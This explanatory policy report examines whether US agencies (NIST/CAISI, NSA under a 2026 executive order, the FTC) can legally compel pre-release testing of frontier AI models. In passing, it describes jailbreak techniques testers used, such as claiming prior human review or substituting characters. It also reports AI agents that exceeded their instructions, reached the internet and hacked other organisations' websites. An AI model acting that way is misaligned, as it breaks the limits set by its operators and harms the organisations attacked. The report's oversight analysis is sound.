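# Whether any US federal agency can compel testing of frontier AI models before release

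## What it takes for an agency to compel testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. The same model can draft contracts, write software, answer medical questions and, without safeguards, help a user break into a computer network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the best-known American frontier models. These companies test their new models before release, and some also let the federal government test them. A Commerce Department office called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the government's testing. It belongs to the department's measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models for testing before release since 2024, and many of the other leading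 developers joined them in May 2026.

All of this happens by agreement. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier-AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The question here is whether any federal agency could require a test from a company that refuses.

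Pre-deployment testing, meaning evaluation before a model reaches customers or the public, has two main parts. The first measures what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Mythos model on a 32-step corporate network attack that would take a person about 20 hours, and found that the model could complete it with some reliability. The second part tests the safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it, and testers look for a "jailbreak", a way of wording or staging a request that gets past both. Measuring raw capability often requires a version with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers never see, so outside testers need the developer to provide it.

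Mythos also made the legal question urgent in 2026. Anthropic held it back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave it first to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities. Ball and Frazier worried that developers were learning what their models could do weeks or months before the hospitals, small firms and election offices that would have to defend themselves.

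On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. A jailbreak report prompted the ban, not a formal testing process, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House settled the details of the voluntary tests in early August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. In mid-October Conner's *The Many Open Questions*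 (2026) noted that the administration had still not published those details.

An agency compels testing, in the sense used here, when it imposes a legal duty backed by a penalty or a court order. Officials without that power can still ask, pay or pressure a company to test its models, but the company can legally refuse. Some observers think "voluntary" is the wrong word for the programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes much the same view from the other side of politics. That may well be right as a description of how companies behave, but it doesn't establish a legal duty to test.

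### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency can bind a private company only as far as an act of Congress allows. Lawyers call that permission statutory authority. The President cannot replace a missing statute with an executive order, because an executive order is an instruction to the executive branch. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills, and the owners sued. The Supreme Court struck the order down in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) because neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised it.

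The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that an executive order can have the force of law only when the President issues it under a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. Executive Order 14409 cites no statute. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the review mandatory without one, and that courts would have stopped it immediately if it had tried.

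Lawyers who have studied the question mostly doubt that any existing statute lets an agency compel testing. Ball and Frazier reviewed the most likely national security laws and found no clear basis for compelled vetting. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* addresses the much broader question of whether existing law could support a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the training and spread of models, and its short answer is no. A statute far too weak to support that system might still let one agency order one test, so each power has to be examined separately. Courts also expect clear words from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance (the major questions doctrine).

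### Five questions

"Mandatory testing" can mean that an agency orders a developer to run tests, which produces new information, or that it only orders the developer to report tests it has already run. Under a reporting requirement, a developer that ran no tests, or only easy ones, can still comply. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 mostly required reporting. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers of certain large models hand over the results of their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

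Instead of ordering a developer to run tests, an agency might demand access to the model so that its own staff can test it. This is more intrusive, because the government gets access to an unreleased product, but also more informative, because the developer no longer chooses the tests. Delaying release requires a separate power. Without it, an agency can lawfully order a test and still receive the results a year after launch. None of these demands is compulsory unless someone can penalize a developer for refusing.

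Congress treats the power to require testing as separate from other regulatory powers. The contents list in the U.S. Code (2020) shows that the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, has one section for testing and others for notices before manufacture, reporting, inspections and subpoenas, and penalties. An agency that has one of these powers does not necessarily have the others.

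For any statute, then, there are five things to ask:

1. Does the power reach an unreleased general-purpose model?
2. Can the agency order tests?
3. Can it demand access to the model?
4. Can it hold back release?
5. Can it punish refusal?

The first question is whether the agency's statute covers the model, since most regulatory statutes apply to a kind of product or a kind of conduct. If the statute does not cover the model, the other questions do not arise. Reporting powers fall under the second question, whether the agency can require testing. If an agency can only collect existing results, the answer is no.

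The answers often depend on small facts, so it helps to consider the same hypothetical company for every agency. A US developer has finished a general-purpose model and will release it in 30 days. It runs the model on its own servers, and customers around the world will send requests and get answers without receiving a copy of the model. Some of its engineers are foreign nationals. It has no federal contract for the model and has published no claims about the model's safety. The government asks to test the model, and the developer declines this request and every later one.

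Each of those facts affects what at least one agency can do. A government buyer can't attach conditions to a contract if the company has no federal contract, and a company that has made no safety claims can't have misled consumers with them. Hosting matters for export law because lawyers dispute whether letting a foreigner query a model amounts to exporting it, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The foreign engineers are a different case because some of them may handle the model itself.

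### A working example: test orders for chemicals

Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act is about as clear a testing power as federal law contains. It covers chemical substances, not AI models, but it shows what Congress writes when it wants an agency to be able to compel a test. The Act, passed in 1976, states as policy that the companies that make and process chemicals are responsible for developing safety information.

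To order a test under the main provision, in section 2603 of the U.S. Code, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must find that a chemical may present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, that existing information is insufficient to determine or predict its effects, and that testing is necessary to provide the missing information. The "may present" standard is deliberately low because the test is meant to establish whether the chemical is harmful. Alternatively, EPA can require testing of chemicals that companies produce in large quantities and that reach people or the environment on a large scale, but it must do so by rule, a general regulation with public notice and comment, rather than by sending an order to named companies.

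Until 2016, EPA could compel a test only by issuing a rule. That year Congress, impatient with EPA's pace, let the agency require tests by order as well and widened the grounds for doing so. EPA can now also order tests when it needs the information for a formal risk evaluation or to review the notice a company files before making a new chemical. It can therefore require testing of products that are not yet on the market, and the statute expressly covers companies that only intend to manufacture.

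An order on these newer grounds includes a statement of need, in which EPA explains what information is missing, how it used the information already available, and why it chose an order over a rule or a negotiated agreement. Any order must name the chemical and specify the test protocols, and an order for a chemical already in use must also set a deadline. EPA must consider the cost of the tests and whether laboratories exist to run them. It must normally start with screening tests and use the results to decide whether more are necessary.

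The companies do the testing and pay for it. Several makers of one chemical may choose one company among them, or an outside laboratory, to do the testing for all of them. A company can get an exemption if its tests would duplicate another company's, but it then owes that company a fair share of the cost. Manufacturers under an order also pay the agency a fee, according to EPA's *TSCA Fees for Test Orders and Enforceable Consent Agreements*. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, a company has 45 days to choose one of five responses: produce the information, submit existing studies, request an exemption, say that the order does not apply to it, or stop making or processing the chemical.

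Under the U.S. Code, a company that refuses to test can be fined up to $37,500 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. EPA's regulations give the amount currently in force, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. Anyone who knowingly or wilfully violates the Act risks up to a year in prison and criminal fines of up to $50,000 a day. A federal court can also order the company to comply, which may matter more to a rich company than the fine. Refusing an inspection, or access to records that the Act covers, is a separate violation.

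EPA still has to defend its orders in court, and it can lose. In March 2022 it ordered seven companies to test how long exposure to 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in chemical production, affects earthworms and birds. The bird test required feeding the chemical continuously to northern bobwhite quail. The Vinyl Institute, a trade group acting for the companies, agreed to run both tests but challenged the quail test in court. In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), Judge Henderson held that the Act requires stronger evidence for a test order than ordinary administrative law would, and that EPA could not meet that standard with files it had disclosed only after the lawsuit began. The court threw out the order and sent the matter back to EPA more than two years after the agency had issued the order.

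That ruling interprets one statute, and Congress could write a standard for AI that is easier to meet. If Congress copied the existing standard, an agency would have trouble defending an order that rested on secret evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government's benchmarks for hacking ability are classified.

Time is the other difficulty. EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* calls the preparation of an order "complex and resource-intensive", and EPA (2022) reports that questions about animal testing alone typically take weeks to months, before staff estimate the cost and the number of companies affected. If Congress gave an agency an exact copy of section 4 for AI models, the example developer would have 45 days to answer an order but only 30 days until release. Section 4 itself doesn't stop a company from selling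 an existing chemical while the tests run; EPA's powers to restrict manufacture and sale are in other sections and have their own conditions. On the five questions, then, section 4 clearly lets an agency order tests, and the penalty section makes those orders enforceable, but section 4 does little to hold back release.

### The stronger form: approval before sale

Under section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce until an approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is in effect. This requirement is called premarket approval. An application for a wholly new drug must include full reports of the investigations into whether it is safe and effective, along with its composition and the methods and facilities used to make it.

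FDA can expect tests of a drug without first finding that it may be dangerous or ordering anyone to run them. The company produces the evidence because it cannot sell the drug without it. The company also bears the consequences of delay, because its drug stays off the market until the trials are done, whereas a chemical already in use stays on the market while EPA writes a test order. If frontier models came under a rule like FDA's, the example developer could keep declining requests, but it could not lawfully release its model in the meantime. Releasing the model anyway would be the offence, as it is for a drug. The U.S. Code prohibits introducing a drug into commerce in violation of section 355, whether or not the drug later hurts anyone.

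## Testing by agreement at NIST and under the 2026 executive order

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, some of his officials publicly compared the review they were planning to an "FDA for AI". FDA's power over new drugs comes from a statute, but NIST has no comparable statute for AI models, and the order could not create one.

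### What Congress lets NIST do

NIST is a measurement laboratory. Its general charter, section 272 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, gives it powers to do research and offer help. It can keep the national standards of measurement, calibrate instruments, help industry develop technology and work with private bodies on technical standards. In the charter's provisions on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, Congress told NIST to support voluntary, industry-led standards. Congress also barred government agencies from regulating companies with information they share with NIST for that work, which is part of why companies can be open with NIST.

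Congress added a section on AI, 278h-1, at the start of 2021. It requires NIST to advance standards and guidelines for AI and to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks, which NIST published in 2023. It also allows NIST to research how to measure whether AI systems are accurate, secure and reliable. Every duty in the section falls on NIST, so a developer does not break federal law by ignoring the framework.

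The third statute, section 3710a, covers cooperative research and development agreements, in which a federal laboratory contributes staff, equipment or know-how, but not money, to joint research with a company, and the company contributes its own resources. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets it obtains from the company, and it can keep the research results confidential for up to five years. These protections matter to a developer sharing an unreleased model. But the statute only allows these agreements and does not require companies to enter them.

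Section 272 has no procedure for ordering a private company to do anything, and no penalty if it refuses. A lawyer looking for an implied testing power would probably start with the section's general wording, which authorises the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST, to take "all actions necessary and appropriate" to carry out the Act's purposes, but those purposes are research and assistance.

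Congress has given NIST compulsory powers before, to investigate building failures. It passed the National Construction Safety Team Act (15 U.S.C. § 7301 et seq.) in 2002, after the World Trade Center collapsed. When a building fails and many people die, or could have died, NIST may send a team to find the technical cause. The team can enter the site, inspect design and maintenance records, and test or remove pieces of the building. NIST can also hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and evidence, and a federal court can enforce the subpoenas.

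NIST can use even these powers only after a building has failed, and it cannot force anyone to adopt the recommendations that result. Because the powers cover only buildings, NIST could not use them to investigate a model that had broken into a hospital's network, let alone one still waiting for release. The Act also weakens any argument that NIST's general charter already contains a power to compel, since Congress would then hardly have needed to spell out entry, inspection and subpoena powers for building collapses.

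### How a CAISI evaluation works

The Biden administration set up NIST's testing unit in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Its duties toward developers did not change with its name. It still has no statute of its own, though some members of Congress want to give it one.

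NIST evaluates models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two, which the institute announced in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. These agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes their purpose as pre-deployment evaluations and other research.

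By then CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the President's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the results "updated MOUs". Government bodies generally use a memorandum of understanding (MOU) to record how two parties intend to work together, and it often creates no enforceable duties.

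The developer then provides the model. Sometimes it provides one with weakened safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The tests focus on national security risks. For example, when the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, they looked at its abilities in hacking, biology and software development. Staff also try to get past the safeguards. In earlier work with Anthropic, testers found that a user could do this by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or by substituting characters in the text.

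Anthropic fixed those flaws. CAISI evaluations lead to changes mainly in this way, with the testers reporting what they found and the developer deciding how to respond. CAISI can't require a repair or a delay. Its findings may still influence an agency with stronger powers, and CAISI played a part in ending the June export restrictions on Anthropic's models.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models. That total doesn't measure how long the testers had with each model or how often a developer changed its plans because of the testing. SecureWorld suggests judging CAISI by whether its assessments change what gets released and how, but the public has little information for doing so. The Congressional Research Service points out that the original agreements made no provision for public transparency about the testing. CAISI did publish some work,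 including an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, but it has since stopped making its reports public. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

A developer can also decline to sign or renew an agreement, since no law requires it to do either. Breaking a promise already made could in principle lead to a contract dispute, if the wording is binding, but that is much less serious than a regulator's fine. The more likely consequences are a worse relationship with the government and some embarrassing headlines.

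### A small office with a temporary head

Because developers can leave, CAISI depends on their confidence more than an ordinary regulator would. But the government gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and its leadership has been unstable. Its director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days in April. SecureWorld attributes this to White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall took over, announced the May agreements and resigned within months. Since then, the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director.

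The Associated Press also reported in November that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who asked not to be named. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, and a developer deciding whether to hand over its most valuable product would have reason to care about either outcome, especially if it was on bad terms with the White House.

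### From the shelved draft to the signed order

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI testing in May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. He cancelled the signing after prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied against the order. He said it might become a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

The scheme was voluntary in both that draft and the signed order. In the passage Lennett quotes from the draft, developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The signed order keeps this arrangement but shortens the window to 30 days. Both versions contain the same clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing, and Lennett calls the two documents nearly identical. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft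 as proposing 90 days of mandatory testing before release, but Lennett has the better evidence because he quotes the draft.

### The order clause by clause

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, is the full text of the order. Much of it concerns computer security inside the government. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen their own systems and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and coordinating fixes, with voluntary help from industry. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 contains all the arrangements for testing models.

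Section 3(a) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, and CISA helps defend civilian networks. A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the President's adviser on cybersecurity), the head of CISA and others. NIST's only role is to advise the lead agencies as they set up the process.

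This test measures only hacking ability, so a model could fall below the threshold even if it were dangerously helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, because the benchmark is classified. The firm also noted that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, although it normally does when a federal agency sets a standard.

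In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from research centers that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure buildings and staff with the right expertise, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

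I find this a sensible repair for a voluntary scheme, though it would add time to a window that lasts at most 30 days.

Under Section 3(b), developers may ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order has no public criteria for choosing them, and Liu wants NIST to publish some. Ropes & Gray points out that early access to the best models could be a considerable commercial advantage.

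Under the order, the period of up to 30 days comes before the release to trusted partners, which would normally precede public release. News reports often describe it instead as a review 30 days before public release. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that offered the government three days would fit the wording, and section 3 does not require it to wait for the results before going ahead.

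Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authorising a compulsory federal "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An executive order could not have created a licensing power without a statute anyway. The clause doesn't take away any power that Congress has given an agency elsewhere, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. It is therefore narrower than Lennett suggests in reading it as explicitly forbidding an FDA for AI. Section 3(c) did not stop the Commerce Department from restricting two Anthropic models under export-control law later that month. The same President or a later one could also revoke the clause with another order.

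Section 5 makes the arrangement depend on money that Congress has already provided, and it gives nobody a right to sue over the order. A developer unhappy with the NSA's decision about its model could not rely on the order in court, and neither could a hospital that thought the government had tested a model badly.

### What the government did next

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. On August 3 the White House announced that it was complete, but didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An unnamed White House official said the work had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way, as Stanciuc reported. The framework was still secret more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for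 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The secrecy makes it hard to say how the programme works in practice, but an unpublished framework resting on a voluntary order can't bind a company that hasn't agreed to it.

In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story that relies on reporting by Politico. The stated reason was to secure American systems first. By October 11 the White House had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Both reports describe a request and neither mentions a legal duty to comply, although a request from the White House can be uncomfortable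 to refuse.

On September 29 the President and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the President's preferred term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

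- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The accord is broader than the June order in that it covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. It also calls for an outside auditor to assess the company's controls, which isn't quite the same as testing a model before release. None of the four layers requires a federal agency to see the model. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, was not among the six signatories. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The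 measures are not law, though the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

On October 4, the President announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Five days later, the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Its leaders added that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

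That wording resembles a regulator's, but a task force needs a statute to require reports, just as NIST needs one to require tests. Neither account of the demand mentions such a statute or a penalty for not reporting. The demand also concerns incidents that have already happened, so a developer could report all of them without ever letting the government test a model.

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to a White House account that Stan cites, they did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system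 for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks.

Clayton was to run a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November the White House fired Cairncross, according to *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A few days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton had taken over the cyber office as well, until the Senate votes on a permanent successor. The June order requires the NSA to consult the National Cyber Director before it designates a model. For now, the official giving that advice also leads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA. This adds to Liu's worry that nobody outside is checking the NSA's work.

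### Is voluntary access enough?

Ball and Frazier argued for a voluntary system in May, a month before the order. Under their proposal, developers would give CAISI access to a model for two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI concluded from published, objective tests that the model would expose hospitals, local governments or other organisations to attack, it would immediately tell CISA. CISA's director would consider whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the legal condition for using emergency powers under the Homeland Security Act. If so, CISA could draw on its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help vulnerable organisations look for weaknesses, analyse malicious software and protect their networks.

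This plan is attractive because it addresses the harm directly. A test helps a rural hospital only if somebody acts on the result, and Ball and Frazier found existing money and powers for that purpose. They also think developers have good reasons to cooperate. They imagine a company releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections, without government testing. If election systems then failed, politicians would blame the model whether or not it was responsible. A short, predictable testing period protects a company against that, and it may also lead Congress to decide that a mandatory system is unnecessary.

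Some evidence supports voluntary testing. Five leading developers had agreements with CAISI by May, some provided versions of their models with weakened safeguards, and Anthropic repaired flaws that testers found. Companies might help less under a mandatory scheme if their lawyers were checking every request.

Ball and Frazier's legal trigger may be harder to satisfy than they suggest. A model's release could plausibly lead to serious attacks somewhere, but "specific" and "imminently" set a high standard, and CAISI might know only that attacks had become easier. The plan also depends on CISA, which the administration has left out of its public discussion of the new task force, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told Geller that without the agency the task force could have trouble working with the operators of critical infrastructure. The government's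 programme also differs from the proposal in putting the NSA in charge of deciding which models matter and keeping the benchmark classified, so its failure wouldn't prove Ball and Frazier wrong.

The larger difficulty is that their incentives work best on companies with reputations to protect. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Meta, for instance, was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. The criteria are already narrow because they cover only hacking ability, whatever threshold the NSA has chosen. Testers who discover on day 25 that a model behaves strangely have no right to continue past day 30.

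The Service raises another risk that would remain even if every developer took part. Federal computer systems would hold sensitive details about the most capable models and the weaknesses those models can exploit, making the systems a target for spies and criminals. A compulsory scheme would have the same problem, probably on a larger scale.

Ropes & Gray expects voluntary schemes with many participants to become, over time, a standard that companies feel they have to meet. A developer that stays out while its competitors take part may face informal pressure from officials and awkward questions from customers. This could close some of the gaps in coverage without a new law. A company willing to put up with the pressure can still refuse, and the courts would have to decide whether officials may lawfully apply it.

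### What happens when the example developer says no

Suppose CAISI and the NSA both ask to test the example developer's model 30 days before release. NIST's AI statute covers AI systems in general, and the June order refers to models "under development", although its framework offers pre-release access only for models with advanced hacking abilities. The answer to the first of the five questions is therefore yes, but only in the sense that the agencies may examine the model if the developer lets them.

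NIST can publish a testing method and the NSA can set a threshold, but the developer can ignore both because neither agency can order it to run tests.

They can't demand access either. After release, CAISI could test the public version much as a customer would, but only with the developer's safeguards in place. It has more freedom with a developer such as DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) so that anyone can download and run them. The example developer keeps its weights on its own servers. Without an agreement, the government would have no right to the version without safeguards, which testers need most, or to any version before launch.

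Neither CAISI nor the NSA can hold back the release. Even if the developer had cooperated and the tests had gone badly, NIST's statutes and the order would still have let it launch on day 30. Neither agency can fine or sue the developer for refusing, because refusing a voluntary test breaks no law. To require testing, the government would have to act through an agency with authority under a different statute.

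## The Federal Trade Commission's power to demand information and impose orders

Unlike NIST, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can make legal demands of almost any company in the country and go to court if the company refuses. Its main statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act, forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce by nearly every for-profit business outside banking and a few other industries. The ban concerns how companies treat people, whatever they sell, so the FTC did not need an AI statute to send legal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, which it did on October 14, 2026, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

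The Commission can make a frontier developer answer questions. The wording of two information-gathering powers determines whether it can also make the developer run a test or hand over a model for others to test. If those powers don't allow this, the Commission has to rely on orders it can impose after a company has broken the law.

### Special reports under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act (15 U.S.C. § 46(b)) lets the Commission order a company to file special reports or answer specific questions in writing about its business, conduct, practices and management. The Commission can require the company to respond under oath. It doesn't have to suspect the company of wrongdoing, so it mostly uses these orders to study whole industries. It can publish what it learns, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

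In September 2025 the Commission sent 6(b) orders to seven companies that offer chatbots as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner, was concerned by reports that employees had warned some companies that they were deploying chatbots without doing enough to protect young users, according to The Washington Times (2025).

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to reply and asked for much of what a safety regulator would want to know. Companies had to describe how they had tested and red-teamed each product before deployment, and the underlying model if they had built it. They had to state the metrics and thresholds they used to decide whether a product was ready, list the safeguards they had considered and rejected, and give the job title of whoever approved the launch. The order also covered products still in development,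 so the Commission evidently believes section 6(b) applies to unreleased products.

A company that had run no tests could have complied by saying so. The order covered information in the company's "possession, custody, or control", and a company that couldn't answer a question fully had to provide what was available and explain the gap.

A commissioner must personally sign every such order, acting under a resolution of the Commission. If a company ignores the order, the Commission can ask the Attorney General to seek a court order compelling compliance. A daily penalty also begins if the company still has not filed 30 days after receiving a notice of default. Congress originally set the penalty at $100 a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. If the example developer received an order with a 45-day deadline today,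 no penalty could begin for at least 75 days, by which time its model would have been on the market for six weeks.

### The salt companies' challenge

The Supreme Court set out how much information an agency may demand in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). A lower court had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and the producers had filed reports showing compliance. About four years later, the Commission ordered much more detailed reports, including price lists. Morton Salt and International Salt refused, and the government sued them to obtain the reports and collect penalties of $100 a day.

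Justice Jackson ruled for the Commission even on the assumption that its demand was a "fishing expedition", as the companies complained. He compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a crime or merely to make sure that nobody has committed one. An agency's demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

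Most demands pass that test. A company that objects to the terms must first raise its objection with the Commission. The salt companies had not done so, and the Court therefore declined to consider whether the order was too burdensome. The companies also argued that the Commission had never used section 6 this way, and Jackson answered that an agency does not lose a power by not using it. That reasoning would help the Commission defend an unusual demand to an AI developer.

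Another part of Jackson's opinion would help the developer. One of the salt companies warned that if the Commission won, it might next make car manufacturers file automobiles as part of their reports. Jackson called the example extravagant and wrote that the limits on what counts as a report would stop the Commission "considerably short" of it.

### Civil investigative demands

The Commission has to use a civil investigative demand when it investigates a possible unfair or deceptive practice. Its consumer protection staff cannot use ordinary subpoenas for this purpose, although journalists often call these demands subpoenas, according to an overview by ANA (2025), the advertisers' trade association.

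Section 57b-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code lets the Commission demand documents, "tangible things", written reports or answers, and oral testimony. The Commission can send a demand to anyone who may hold relevant evidence, including people it does not suspect. It must state the conduct it is investigating and the law that conduct may have broken. As with a 6(b) order, a commissioner must sign the demand.

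The Commission first used this power on a frontier developer in 2023, when it sent OpenAI a demand of about 20 pages, which The Washington Post published that July. Most of it concerned privacy and false statements about real people. The Commission also asked how OpenAI assessed a new model's risks before release.

The 2026 investigation is broader. It began in the summer, and the Commission confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that AI companies had by then disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked other organisations' websites. The October demands, which a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News, are each more than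 50 pages long. Curi reports that they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that the Commission plans to make senior executives testify.

None of these accounts mentions an order to run a new test. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities. Curi expects demands to outside AI organisations to follow. The Commission can demand test results from the developer or the evaluator, whose files may contain results that the developer would rather keep private.

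A company has 20 days, or until the deadline for answering if that comes sooner, to ask the Commission to change or withdraw the demand. The deadline for the disputed parts is suspended while the Commission decides. If the company still refuses, the Commission must petition a federal district court, and the company faces punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. The example developer could file its objections on day 20 and release its model on day 30 without producing anything it objected to.

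It could also object that the Commission has no authority to investigate an unreleased model. Section 57b-1 defines an investigation as an inquiry into whether someone "is or has been engaged in" an unfair or deceptive practice, but does not mention future conduct. For antitrust investigations, Congress expressly included preparations for a merger, so it knew how to cover planned conduct.

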